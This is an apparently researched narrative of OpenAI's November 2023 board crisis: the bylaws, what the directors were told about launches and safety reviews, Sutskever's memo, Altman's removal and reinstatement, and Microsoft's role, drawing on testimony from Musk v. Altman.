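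The exact rules in 2023 are a little uncertain. The 2016 bylaws allowed at most seven directors, but the board had eight by 2019, so OpenAI had presumably amended them. Majority rule seems to have remained. *Non-profit motives* describes a majority's right to add or remove directors. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026) reports that the law professor David Schizer, an expert witness for Musk in 2026, found that until October 2025 a simple majority could dismiss the chief executive.

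If the rest of the 2016 text still applied, the board's crudest actuator, dismissing the chief executive, was also the easiest to use without warning. The board could dismiss an officer or hold back a release only at a meeting, with 48 hours' notice to every director, or with the written consent of all directors. But a bare majority of the members could remove a director in writing, without notice. Four directors could therefore remove Altman and Brockman from the board and then, as the only remaining directors, dismiss Altman as chief executive by unanimous written consent. To hold back a product while Altman and Brockman were still directors, the same four would have had to give them both two days' notice of a meeting.

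## What the directors were told, 2022 to November 2023

Most of the public evidence about what OpenAI's directors knew comes from *Musk v. Altman*, the suit in which Elon Musk accused the company's leaders of abandoning its charitable purpose. In 2025, before the trial, lawyers questioned the main participants under oath. The court unsealed parts of these depositions in January 2026, and a jury in Oakland, California, heard recordings and live witnesses that spring. Toner had already accused Altman of repeated dishonesty in 2024, though not under oath, in an interview that Fortune described as her first extensive remarks on the crisis.

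Nearly every witness had an interest in the story. Altman was a defendant. Toner and McCauley were explaining a decision that had led them to lose their board seats. Shivon Zilis, a director until March 2023, works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, now runs a rival company. Sutskever has also founded an AI company, but he still owned part of OpenAI when he testified and thought OpenAI was probably paying his lawyers. *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026) reports that Sutskever had about $4 billion in vested shares when the board dismissed Altman, so he had little financial reason to unsettle the company.

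Heath also published the exchange that comes closest to an official list of reasons for the dismissal. A lawyer asked McCauley about six incidents in turn, and she agreed that each had contributed, mostly with little more than a "yes". Her answers are good evidence of what the directors believed, but weaker evidence that each incident happened as the lawyer described it.

### A launch and a fund

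OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. According to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026), Toner testified that she learned of the launch from screenshots on Twitter. She was not surprised, because she was used to the board being poorly informed, but she concluded that Altman was not motivated to help the directors oversee the company. The launch was among the six incidents that McCauley confirmed. Zilis testified that the "entire board" had expressed extreme concern about a launch "without any semblance of board communication", and that this was the first worry about Altman she raised inside OpenAI.

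Zilis can hardly have meant the entire board, since three of its members worked at the company that was releasing the product. The three women agree on the central point, and Altman does not appear to have denied it. It is less clear whether he did anything wrong. Chief executives do not usually clear every product with their directors, and no known rule obliged Altman to clear this one. The directors also knew something about the technology, because in the summer of 2022 OpenAI had shown them GPT-4, which it would release the following year. But whatever its formal powers, a board cannot stop a release that it first hears about from the public.

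The OpenAI Startup Fund invested in young companies, and OpenAI contributed engineers' time to some of them. Toner testified that founders and investors at a dinner asked D'Angelo how the fund worked and whether it created conflicts with OpenAI's own investors. He emailed the board to find out, and in the exchange that followed the directors learned that Altman owned the fund. It was worth $175 million, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of a book excerpt by the *Wall Street Journal* reporter Keach Hagey, who relied on insiders' accounts.

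The directors first asked whether the arrangement was fair to OpenAI's investors, who might not share in the fund's gains. They then asked why Altman had not told the board about it. He sat on the board as a director with no financial interest in OpenAI, and his voting rights partly depended on that.

Altman answered this accusation under oath, in testimony covered by Lopatto and Field (2026) in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*. He said that he had never received any money from the fund and had only temporarily been its general partner, the role that controls a fund. He also said that he was the only member of the executive team without OpenAI equity, and that giving the role to anyone else would have had bad tax consequences.

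Both accounts could be true. Altman could have owned the fund on paper, for a mundane reason, without profiting from it. If so, the directors' suspicion about money was mistaken, but their complaint about disclosure is still valid. They were supposed to judge whether a colleague had a conflict of interest, and they learned about his ownership of the fund because one of them went to a dinner.

### Three episodes at the Deployment Safety Board

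Three other episodes, which concerned the DSB, bear more directly on safety because the directors' process model depended on their knowing which AI models had passed review.

By Hagey's account, Altman told the directors in the winter of 2022 that the DSB had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, but Toner later learned that it had approved only one. Hagey's sources were not under oath, but McCauley was when she agreed that Altman's statement was a factor in his dismissal. In her published answer, she did not say how many enhancements the DSB had approved or whether OpenAI released the other two.

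In the second episode, Microsoft tested GPT-4 on the public in India before the DSB had reviewed it. *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* reports that the model reached users through Microsoft's search engine, Bing. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety employee, told the jury about the release. She did not think it posed a huge risk but worried about the precedent. Campbell was not a director, so her testimony supports the claim that the release skipped review but not the claim about what Altman told the board. The main sworn source for that is McCauley, who agreed that Altman had failed to disclose the release. It is unclear when Altman found out. If he learned late, the fault lies partly with Microsoft, which shared responsibility for the DSB and bypassed it.

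The dispute over GPT-4 Turbo, a newer version of GPT-4 that OpenAI announced in November 2023, has the best witness. Murati testified that Altman told her OpenAI's legal department had decided that a new model did not need to go through the DSB. *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* (Peters, 2026) reports that she answered "No" when asked whether this was true. She had checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel, and found that his account and Altman's "were not the same thing". To be safe, she sent the model through the DSB anyway. *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her* says that *The New Yorker* identified the model as GPT-4 Turbo.

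Murati called the difference between Altman's and Kwon's statements a "misalignment", a milder word than "lie". Altman might have misheard Kwon or drawn a conclusion from a vaguer remark. But Murati heard Altman's statement herself and compared it with Kwon's, and the directors did neither. Asked about this incident, McCauley said "we saw screenshots to that effect".

The accusation had grown by the time of the trial, when Musk's lawyer asked David Schizer, the expert on nonprofit governance, to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review. Schizer answered that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model proved safe, according to Piedmont Exedra, a local news site. He may be right in principle, but the assumption conflicts with Murati's testimony that the model did go through the DSB. Her testimony supports the narrower charge that Altman misstated legal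 advice in a way that could have led OpenAI to skip a review.

Of the three episodes, only the one in India clearly involved a product reaching the public without review. Passing review also gave only modest assurance that a product was safe. Toner testified that building AI models was "more like alchemy than chemistry", that there was no clear-cut way to test them for safety, and that the DSB's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time.

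### Who would sit on the board

Several disputes concerned who should sit on the board. In the first, according to Toner, Altman emailed the directors in April 2023 to suggest that D'Angelo step down because his company, Quora, had a product that used language models from OpenAI and its competitors. The board had recently agreed that a conflict was unacceptable if a director was closely involved with a company training its own advanced models, and Quora did not train any. When Toner pointed this out, Brockman gave another reason: D'Angelo was both a customer and a director, and this was causing confusion inside OpenAI.

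At Toner's urging, Altman agreed to talk to D'Angelo about how he communicated with staff. She later found out that Altman had mentioned only that he disliked the product's use of models from Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI leaders. Toner inferred that Altman and Brockman wanted D'Angelo off the board because he had become a more active director after seeing GPT-4. The emails would show what reasons the two men gave, but not whether those reasons were sincere.

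The directors also argued over whom to add. The candidates included four AI safety specialists: Dan Hendrycks, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt and Ajeya Cotra. Toner testified that Altman stalled and generally proposed people with commercial start-up backgrounds, and that this contributed significantly to the deadlock. McCauley agreed that failing to add a safety expert had made the directors' concerns worse. Preferring candidates with business experience is not dishonest, and a company growing as fast as OpenAI arguably needed some on its board.

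Toner was more troubled by a proposed donation, which she took as a sign of disregard for the board's independence. Will Hurd had left the board to run for president, and Altman expected him to return. By her account, Altman wanted to give several hundred thousand dollars of his own money to Hurd's campaign. This time the directors heard about the plan early enough to stop it, and Altman dropped the idea after Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo objected.

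The last dispute began in October 2023, when Toner published a paper that implied some criticism of OpenAI's approach to safety. Sutskever recalled in his deposition that it also praised Anthropic. He thought it "not far from obviously inappropriate" for an OpenAI director to publish the paper. He discussed her removal with Altman and at one point expressed support for it.

*All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* (Field and Lopatto, 2026) reports that Altman told Sutskever that McCauley, another director, had suggested Toner should resign. McCauley said she had never suggested it. Under oath, she confirmed that Altman's misrepresentation of her view was one of the reasons for his dismissal.

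Altman, Brockman and Sutskever together were one vote short of removing Toner, so Altman's report to Sutskever that McCauley agreed would have implied that they had enough votes. The directors could check this unusually easily, because Sutskever knew what Altman had told him and McCauley knew what she had said. They could find the discrepancy by comparing notes, without an informant. It may still have been an innocent misunderstanding, since McCauley might have said something ambiguous.

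### From Murati to a 52-page memo

Murati had complained about Altman more than a year before the board acted. In a document dated 30 September 2022, which she apparently shared with him directly, she wrote that "constant panic" about projects and people was causing chaos. She also objected to the company's focus on reaching $100 million in revenue, Field reports. According to a filing by Musk's lawyers, Microsoft had made that sum a condition of its next $10 billion. Murati asked Altman to bring concerns to her rather than to other people.

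Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. He testified on 1 October 2025 that removing him had not seemed feasible until departures left a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam". Toner said the process began with the conversation in which Sutskever told her his concerns. He then talked to D'Angelo and McCauley, and one or all of the three asked him for supporting material. He thought the request most likely came from D'Angelo, who asked whether he had screenshots.

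Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo that, on its first page, accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of setting them against one another. He sent it only to the three independent directors, by disappearing email, because he worried that it would leak. He withheld it from Altman because he thought that Altman, if he knew about the discussions, "would just find a way to make them disappear". Sutskever believed the right response was to dismiss Altman. He also wrote a similar memo about Brockman.

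OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, asked Sutskever during the deposition where the material had come from. He said that most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. They included text messages between Altman and Brockman and a copy of Murati's review of Altman. The section on GPT-4 Turbo was about what Altman had told Murati about Kwon's opinion, and every screenshot in it came from her. Sutskever had not spoken to Kwon. He did not know whether the model had gone through the DSB, or whether Altman had wanted it to. He said he thought he knew at the time, but "in hindsight, I realize that I didn't know it."

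Some claims had reached Sutskever through more than one person. He wrote that Altman had lost an earlier job, running the start-up investor Y Combinator, for similar behaviour. He got this from Murati, who got it from Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer. Sutskever did not ask Lightcap about it. He also did not raise Murati's allegation of retaliation with a colleague who had sat in on meetings between her and Altman. When Eddy asked why he had not spoken to the people he named, he replied, "It didn't occur to me." He said he had "fully believed" Murati.

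He had suggested in the memo that the directors talk to some of these people, including the researchers Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder. He did not know whether anyone had done so and did not recall discussing it with other directors. Toner testified that the directors did not hear Altman's or Brockman's side before they acted and did not pull either man's personnel file.

However, Sutskever was a direct witness to events in the memo's section on Jakub Pachocki, a senior researcher. He said that Altman had told him and Pachocki conflicting things about how the company would be run. This made him a better source but also a party to the dispute. According to press reports in 2023, Altman reduced Sutskever's role that October. Sutskever has not withdrawn the accusations. When Eddy asked whether he had since learned facts that changed his view about GPT-4 Turbo, he said no. He said he had learned the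 importance of first-hand knowledge, and that second-hand knowledge "is an invitation for further investigation". At the trial he confirmed that he had written the memo.

*The New Yorker* described a larger file in April 2026, an annotated dossier of about 70 pages that Sutskever and others had compiled at the board's request from internal messages, documents and photographs. It contained the same accusation of a consistent pattern of lying. The extra pages may be the memo about Brockman, though that is a guess.

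The directors also talked to Murati directly. Toner testified that these conversations were a significant factor in the decision to dismiss Altman, and that Murati's and Sutskever's concerns had "materially advanced" the board's own. But Murati, who publicly supported Altman's return within days of his dismissal, testified that her criticism was "completely management related". She wanted Altman to lead clearly and to stop undermining her. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) quotes her main complaint as Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person".

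Murati's description does not fully settle how useful her evidence was to the board. An executive who misreports legal advice about a safety review creates a management problem for the colleague who has to sort it out, but also a safety problem for directors who are relying on the review. Murati had not set out to show that OpenAI was dangerous, however, and apparently had not wanted Altman dismissed, so the directors drew a conclusion from her material that she did not share.

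At the trial, Altman disputed testimony that he was dishonest. He told the court, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," according to *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026). He also said he felt bad about the "misunderstandings" with the board. The only episode he addressed individually in his reported answers was the startup fund.

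### What a board can conclude from one source

The directors' information came by several routes, and some of it was much easier to check than the rest.

| Episode | How it reached the outside directors | What could have confirmed it |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT launch | Public posts on Twitter | Their own knowledge that nobody had told them |
| Startup fund | D'Angelo's dinner conversation, then emails with Altman | The fund's legal documents |
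| Three GPT-4 enhancements | Altman's assurance, which Toner later found to be wrong | The DSB's record of approvals |
| GPT-4 in India | Not from Altman, by McCauley's account | A list of releases, set against the DSB's record |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Murati's screenshots, mainly through Sutskever | Kwon, and the DSB's record |
| McCauley's view of Toner | Altman's remark to Sutskever | McCauley herself |

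McCauley testified that she had been "cautiously optimistic" about OpenAI's nonprofit structure when she joined the board in 2018. But the structure depended on the company's leaders keeping the board informed. She said that by late 2023 "we had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us."

A board in that position can tell that its feedback is unreliable, but it learns little about the actual state of the process it oversees. When most information passes through the chief executive, a lack of bad news may mean that nothing went wrong or that nobody told the directors. Each discrepancy they stumble on should also lower their confidence in the reports they have not checked. The directors did not learn from these episodes that any particular OpenAI model was dangerous.

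In their public announcement, the directors claimed only that Altman "was not consistently candid" and that this had hindered the board's work. The evidence supports that claim much better than it would have supported a claim of imminent danger. A board does not have to prove harm, or even deliberate lying, to decide that it cannot work with a chief executive whose reports it has to verify.

A board that relies on a single informant can also count the same evidence twice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that directors think an accusation is as likely to be true as false. They then hear it from a witness who is four times as likely to make it if it is true as if it is false. They should now put the chance that it is true at 80%. A second, independent witness of the same quality would raise this to about 94%, but one who only repeated the first would leave it at 80%. The directors were in much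 the same position with GPT-4 Turbo. They had Murati's word and Sutskever's memo, but Sutskever's knowledge of the matter came from Murati.

Only part of the directors' case rested on Murati. They had learned about the ChatGPT launch, the startup fund, the attempt to remove D'Angelo and the report of McCauley's view in other ways. Those episodes gave them reason to believe her when she described similar behaviour. They had less reason to treat the details of the memo as established, and they would need those details if anyone asked them to explain themselves.

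Checking the accusations with Kwon or Lightcap risked alerting Altman. Both worked for him, and he might have heard about a question to either within the hour. If Sutskever was right that Altman would have made the discussions disappear, an investigation could have ended the board's chance to act. The directors chose secrecy over better evidence. But Sutskever's fear was untested, and he was also the person making the accusations.

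Each director could inspect the charity's records, and a routine request for the DSB's decisions, made months earlier, need not have alarmed anyone. Those decisions could have resolved the dispute over the three enhancements, and later shown whether GPT-4 Turbo had passed review, without the directors having to rely on Altman or Murati. The release in India would have been harder to catch because the DSB might have had no record of a model that nobody had submitted to it. The directors would also have needed a list of everything OpenAI and Microsoft had released.

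## The removal and its reversal, 16 to 22 November 2023

On Thursday 16 November 2023, Toner, McCauley, D'Angelo and Sutskever signed a document that ended Altman's employment and named Murati interim chief executive. According to Field, the four were unanimous. GeekWire, which reviewed more than 200 documents from *Musk v. Altman*, reports that they told Murati the same night, giving her less than 24 hours to prepare. According to Field and Lopatto (2026), Toner testified that the board had no input from Microsoft or any other investor or customer.

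### Friday: the dismissal

On Friday 17 November, Murati phoned Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, to tell them of the decision 10 to 15 minutes before Altman heard the news. Scott wrote to colleagues that Murati "sounded like she had been run over by a truck".

The directors told Altman of the decision at noon, San Francisco time. He testified that they refused to go into the reasons, saying only that he had not been consistently candid. According to Lopatto and Field (2026), he warned them that announcing the decision in a blog post would throw the company into chaos, and they answered that it was too late to stop it.

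In the post, OpenAI (2023) announced that Altman would leave his job and the board. It said the directors had concluded, after a "deliberative review process", that he was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", and that this had hindered the board's work. They no longer had confidence in his ability to lead the company. Lopatto (2026) reports that Sutskever later told the jury the directors had chosen the words "not consistently candid" carefully.

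The post gave no example and did not mention the DSB, the startup fund or Sutskever's memo, so readers could not tell whether the problem was safety, money or Altman's private conduct. Lopatto recalls speculation that Altman had done something criminal, though a leaked internal memo soon ruled out "malfeasance". Nadella testified that he never got a more specific explanation than the one in the post. He called the board's handling of the dismissal "amateur city", according to GeekWire.

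The directors expected "a seamless transition" under Murati, noting that she already led OpenAI's research, product and safety work. Brockman would step down as chairman but keep his job and report to the new chief executive. The directors did not state outright in the post that they had removed him from the board, but they left his name off the list of current members.

Brockman resigned within hours, as did Jakub Pachocki, the head of research, and a handful of other researchers. Scott wrote that a "whole horde" of employees had contacted Altman and Brockman to say they would resign too.

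By Friday evening, the board had used its strongest actuator, dismissal, and it had formally worked. Altman had lost his job and his board seat, and the board's chosen replacement was running the company. The first opposing pressure came from staff, who could leave without anyone's vote.

### Saturday's talks

Less than a day after the dismissal, the directors were discussing Altman's return. When Nadella texted him at 7:42 on Saturday morning, Altman replied that he was on a board call, apparently with OpenAI's directors. He testified that he was still very angry but was willing to come back under different conditions. *The New Yorker* later reported that one of these conditions was that everyone who had supported his removal resign from the board. According to news reports that weekend, the directors agreed in principle to step down but then let a deadline pass.

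Investors had no power to remove a director, so they relied on persuasion. According to press reports, several wanted Altman back, including Sequoia Capital, Tiger Global and Thrive Capital, which was preparing to lead a tender offer. Investors also reportedly drew up a list of possible new directors that included Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce.

Microsoft was preparing an alternative in case the talks failed. At 8:25 on Saturday evening, Nadella sent Altman a message from Brad Smith, Microsoft's president and top lawyer. Smith's team had done the legal work for a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc. (for "responsible artificial intelligence"), and would file the papers as soon as the state office opened on Monday. Smith wrote that Microsoft could then fund the subsidiary and support Altman "in whatever way is needed", and Altman acknowledged the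 message.

Nadella later confirmed in a deposition that Microsoft had estimated it would cost roughly $25 billion to absorb OpenAI's team. That amount would have matched employees' pay and the equity OpenAI had promised them.

### A call with Anthropic

The directors also briefly considered a merger with Anthropic. Sutskever testified that under the proposal, Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. He first dated the proposal to Saturday, then said it might have been Sunday. He did not know whether Toner or Anthropic had made the first approach, but he remembered Toner telling the other directors about it on a call.

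A second call followed with Anthropic's leaders, including its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his sister Daniela, who had both left senior roles at OpenAI in 2020. The Information reports that a merger could have put Dario Amodei in charge of OpenAI. Sutskever testified that Anthropic's side was excited but raised practical obstacles, which he could not identify. The discussions lasted "extremely briefly".

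Sutskever said he had been very unhappy about the idea of merging with Anthropic, but that the other directors were "a lot more supportive", Toner most of all. Toner denied this when the deposition became public. Marketing AI Institute's *OpenAI’s Bombshell Deposition* quotes her post, in which she wrote that she "wasn't the one who made the board <> Anthropic call happen". She also disagreed that directors other than Sutskever had supported a merger.

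Toner confirmed in her testimony that the board had discussed a merger and making Dario Amodei chief executive of OpenAI. She called it "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options". This does not contradict her denial, since she could consider an option without supporting it. Sutskever strongly opposed the merger and may have mistaken other directors' willingness to listen for enthusiasm. The public evidence does not establish who made the first approach.

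The directors could replace the chief executive on their own authority, but they probably could not have completed a merger with a rival without Microsoft's approval. According to an OpenAI memo from June 2019, which GeekWire found among the exhibits, a merger needed approval from limited partners who had contributed a majority of the money. Microsoft had contributed 85% at the time. A Microsoft executive later testified that the company's approval rights also covered OpenAI's 2025 restructuring, so they were presumably in force in 2023.

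### Would OpenAI's destruction serve its mission?

The directors also met OpenAI's executives during those days. According to Sutskever's testimony, the executives warned that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner replied that it would be consistent with the mission, and Sutskever thought she had put it "even more directly than that".

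In their letter of 20 November, as quoted in Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves*, employees similarly accused the directors of telling senior managers that OpenAI's destruction "would be consistent with the mission". Sutskever signed the letter, so his testimony is not fully independent of it, but he was in the room and recalled who had said it. Neither source includes Toner's full answer or her reasons.

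Her view had some support in OpenAI's own documents. The charity existed to benefit the public rather than to preserve a particular business, and OpenAI had promised in its Charter to stop competing with a safer rival in some circumstances. A director who thought the company had become dangerous, and that nobody could correct it, might reasonably have preferred to let it fail.

But if OpenAI had collapsed, its staff could have moved together to Microsoft and continued their work there, at an ordinary corporation whose directors owed no duty to OpenAI's mission. The board had also not accused OpenAI of being an immediate danger. When asked for his own view, Sutskever said that he could imagine extreme circumstances in which destroying the company would serve the mission, but that in November 2023 the answer was "definitely 'No' for me".

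### Sunday: the interim chief executive changes sides

On Sunday 19 November, Altman and Brockman went to OpenAI's offices to negotiate, with Nadella as mediator. Murati, whom the board had chosen to replace Altman, was still interim chief executive. She wanted both men back and was using her position to bring Altman back. Altman asked her in a message whether D'Angelo knew that she had rehired him, and she said yes. It is unclear what job she had given him or whether the rehiring had any legal effect.

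Toner said Murati had told the directors that she did not want to serve unless they could "legitimize" their decision. Toner thought Murati was the one who could do that, by telling her team that her own conversations with the directors had been a significant factor in the dismissal. In Toner's view, Murati failed to see this, "either willfully or not", and was "totally uninterested" in telling them. Toner said Murati "was waiting to see which way the wind would blow" and did not realise that her own stance would determine the outcome.

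Murati described the weekend differently. She testified that OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart" and that she wanted Altman back, according to Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026). In her view, the board had not been transparent or followed a process people could trust. Her explanation is consistent with her actions that weekend, but it does not address why she did not let her staff know that she had played a part in the dismissal.

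The directors now decided to replace Murati. In a statement, they stood by Altman's removal as "the only path to advance and defend the mission of OpenAI" and said that his behaviour and lack of transparency had "undermined the board's ability to effectively supervise the company". The statement was somewhat more detailed than Friday's announcement but still contained no example. Murati told Nadella that she was "not putting [her] name on this", which seems to refer to the statement.

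Murati and Altman exchanged 78 text messages between early Sunday evening and Monday morning. Altman wrote that D'Angelo was trying to get the directors to agree to "a configuration". He and Nadella had told D'Angelo that the configuration did not work and that they needed to start on "plan b". Altman then asked how things were going, because "satya and others" were anxious. Murati answered, "Directionally very bad. Sam this is very bad." Fortune (2026) reports that the exchange inspired many jokes online during the trial.

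Altman asked to join the directors' meeting, and Murati told him they did not want him there. He offered to "just walk away" if that would help. She replied that the directors were convinced of their decision and had explained their reasons to her. When Altman objected that they had been "saying all weekend they wanted me back", she wrote that they wanted a new chief executive that night, and that it would not be her. Altman asked who it was. She wrote that they had chosen a "rando twitch guy", a phrase that Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week* also quotes. She wrote that she was "hoping Satya can help undo this".

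The "twitch guy" was Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming company Twitch. The board had reportedly approached at least two other technology executives, Nat Friedman and Alexandr Wang, who declined. Field dates Murati's "very bad" message to around 2:30 on Monday morning, but she wrote it before the board installed Shear on Sunday night. The exhibits may use another time zone. For example, 2:30 on Monday morning in Universal Time was 6:30 on Sunday evening in San Francisco.

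When the directors appointed Shear, they used their power to choose the chief executive for the second time in three days. Shear was an outsider who had played no part in the dispute. According to PYMNTS, he announced that one of his main aims was to investigate the process behind Altman's removal, which he said had "seriously damaged our trust". Dozens of employees responded to his appointment by announcing their resignations.

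### Microsoft's offer

Late on Sunday, after the directors had confirmed that Altman would not return, Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman, "together with colleagues", would join Microsoft to lead a new advanced AI research team. He promised to move quickly to give them the resources they needed. Fortune (2023) reported that Nadella had been working to get both men reinstated at OpenAI as recently as that evening, and that hiring them would probably protect Microsoft's share price when the markets opened.

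In his deposition, Nadella said hiring them was "definitely not my preferred thing". He thought the worst outcome would have been for OpenAI's people to leave and join Microsoft's competitors. At the trial, he said he had also worried about Altman and Brockman starting a new company. He wanted to "hang onto the band that created all this technology, one way or the other".

Altman testified that he was tempted to do pure research at Microsoft, where he could have made a lot of money and had an easier life. He said he went back to OpenAI because he cared about the mission and the people.

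By Monday, OpenAI employees were saying that Microsoft had assured them that everyone who wanted to join, not just the two founders, would have a job. Murati asked Nadella for a public statement of support that would bring the team together, because it was "very important that we don't lose researchers to Demis or Elon" (Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk).

### Monday: the employees' letter

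In overnight messages before the board received the employees' letter, Altman asked Murati whether it was time to send it. She replied that it "wouldn't matter", because the directors "don't care if everyone quits" and just did not want Altman's "hand on agi". She was summarising the directors' position while trying to reverse it, so her message is weak evidence of what they had told her.

The letter became public on Monday 20 November. Its signatories wrote that the way the board had dismissed Altman and removed Brockman had "undermined our mission and company", and that the directors were not competent to oversee OpenAI. They complained that the board had given no evidence for its allegations. They added that senior managers had suggested that the directors resign in favour of a qualified board and had worked "around the clock" to reach an agreement. InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers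 Demand Board Resignations in Letter* also quotes their complaint that the directors had replaced Murati within two days "against the best interests of the company".

Murati was the first person to sign the letter. If Toner's testimony is right, the letter's account of Murati's replacement omitted that she had been unwilling to stay in the job on the board's terms.

The signatories demanded that every current director resign, that the board appoint two new lead independent directors, "such as Bret Taylor and Will Hurd", and that it reinstate Altman and Brockman. Otherwise, they wrote, the employees "may choose to resign" and join the Microsoft subsidiary. They then stated more firmly that they would do so "imminently" unless the board complied.

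Reported numbers of signatories vary because the letter stayed open. On Monday, Fortune (2023) counted more than 500 signatures out of 700 employees, and *OpenAI Staff Threaten to Quit Unless Board Resigns* later put the number above 730. Good Morning America's *Hundreds of OpenAI workers threaten to leave after Sam Altman ousted* (2023) gave a lower figure on Tuesday, at least 725 out of about 770, which was presumably slightly out of date. The best-known count is 745 of 770, or 97%. Field's "more than 750" covers the days that followed and is probably a later total. On either count, almost the whole company had signed.

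Sutskever also signed the petition. Early on Monday morning, Murati told Scott that they were "close to having the board resign". When Scott asked whether it was "for real this time", she said she thought so because "Ilya signed our petition." Also on Monday, Sutskever wrote in a post reproduced by DailyAI, "I deeply regret my participation in the board's actions." He said he had never intended to harm OpenAI and would do everything he could to reunite it.

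After Sutskever changed his mind, Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo still had a majority, with three of the four remaining votes on the board. If the 2016 bylaws still applied, they could also remove a director in writing, without a meeting. However, all three now had to agree on every decision, because losing any one of them would have produced a tie.

### Tuesday: choosing a new board

On the morning of Tuesday 21 November, Altman told Nadella and Scott that he had a "positive update, ish". Shear was talking to the remaining directors, and a five-member board looked possible. Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, was confirmed, but other seats were still open. Altman asked Microsoft's executives what they thought of the candidates.

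Scott responded to the suggestion of Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business, with "strong strong no". Nadella also objected to Bing Gordon, a veteran games executive who had spent 14 years on Amazon's board. At the trial, Nadella acknowledged that he had opposed both because of their ties to companies that compete with Microsoft in AI. The Microsoft executives suggested 14 other people, several from media, retail technology and finance. Musk's lawyer asked Nadella why none of his suggestions had a background in safety. Nadella answered that he did not think safety was the problem, and that OpenAI needed a board with "the right sort of maturity to make sure that OpenAI doesn't blow up".

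By evening the proposed board had shrunk to three directors: Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo. Altman would return as chief executive but not to the board. Smith called Summers smart "but so mercurial" and thought the choice "too risky" because Summers would help decide Altman's future. Altman said he would accept it, writing "it's bullshit but i want to save this", and asked whether the Microsoft executives could live with it. Nadella asked for Summers' phone number.

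Musk's lawyers presented the messages as a sign of how much influence Microsoft had over a board where it had no seat. GeekWire described that influence as "closer to a shadow veto". Nadella testified that Altman had started the discussion and that the board was free to ignore Microsoft's suggestions.

The outcome gives some support to both views. Greene and Gordon did not join the board, although the messages alone do not prove that Microsoft's objections were the reason. None of the 14 people Microsoft suggested joined the initial board either, and only one, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former chief executive of the Gates Foundation, became a director later. Summers joined despite Smith's doubts. Microsoft clearly had a say in who would supervise OpenAI, while the public, which the charity was meant to benefit, seems to have had no comparable say.

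### The settlement

OpenAI announced an "agreement in principle" late on Tuesday 21 November in San Francisco (22 November on the east coast). Fortune (2023) reported that Altman would return as chief executive, with a new initial board of Taylor (chair), Summers and D'Angelo. A week later, on 29 November, OpenAI confirmed that Altman was formally back and that Microsoft would have a non-voting observer on the board (Fortune, 2023).

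| | Before 17 November | Under the settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Chief executive and director | Chief executive, without a board seat |
| Greg Brockman | President and chairman of the board | Back in the company's leadership, without a board seat |
| Ilya Sutskever | Chief scientist and director | Off the board, with his future role at the company under discussion |
| Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley | Directors | Off the board |
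| Adam D'Angelo | Director | Director |
| Bret Taylor | No role | Chair of the board |
| Lawrence Summers | No role | Director |
| Mira Murati | Chief technology officer | Chief technology officer again |
| Microsoft | No seat | Non-voting observer |

Shear gave up the post of chief executive after only a few days. In a message to staff, Altman credited him with "a key and constructive role" in reaching the agreement and said that OpenAI had lost no employees or customers. Pachocki and two other researchers who had left returned to the company.

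The employees got only part of what they had demanded. They had asked for every director to resign, but D'Angelo kept his seat, and Hurd did not return to the board. Altman and Brockman got their jobs back but gave up their board seats. No OpenAI employee now sat on the board, and any two of its three directors could carry a vote.

The old board had to agree to all of this. Only the directors could choose new directors, so neither the staff nor the investors could have installed Taylor and Summers without the board's consent. Toner and McCauley's last significant act as directors was therefore to hand their authority to people they had not originally chosen. Altman thanked Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo for working with him on the solution.

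The settlement also included an investigation. In OpenAI's 29 November message, Taylor promised that an independent committee of the board would oversee "a review of the recent events". He and Summers became its members. On 8 December he announced that they had interviewed several leading law firms and chosen two lawyers from WilmerHale, Anjan Sahni and Hallie B. Levin. Altman had proposed Taylor and Summers as directors while negotiating his return, and they would now oversee the inquiry into his dismissal. Neither Altman nor Taylor told staff whether the findings would become public.

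## Why the removal did not hold

The directors who dismissed Sam Altman agreed to take him back, although they had the formal power to refuse. There are several explanations, and more than one can be true. A common one is that employees, investors and Microsoft could all abandon OpenAI, which left the board with authority in name only. Other people think the directors carried out a workable decision badly, or that the decision itself was wrong. The outcome may also have been a partial success for the directors, who won an investigation and kept Altman off the board for a time.

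### Staff and suppliers who could leave

OpenAI could not operate without skilled staff, money and computing power, and the directors could not force anyone to supply them. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* explains that OpenAI's designers had protected the board from investors, who in most companies exert control through votes and lawsuits. But OpenAI had also given stakes in its future profits to its employees and to Microsoft, its main supplier of computing power. The chapter calls them "superstakeholders". They want profit as much as any shareholder does, and unlike most shareholders they can cripple the company by leaving.

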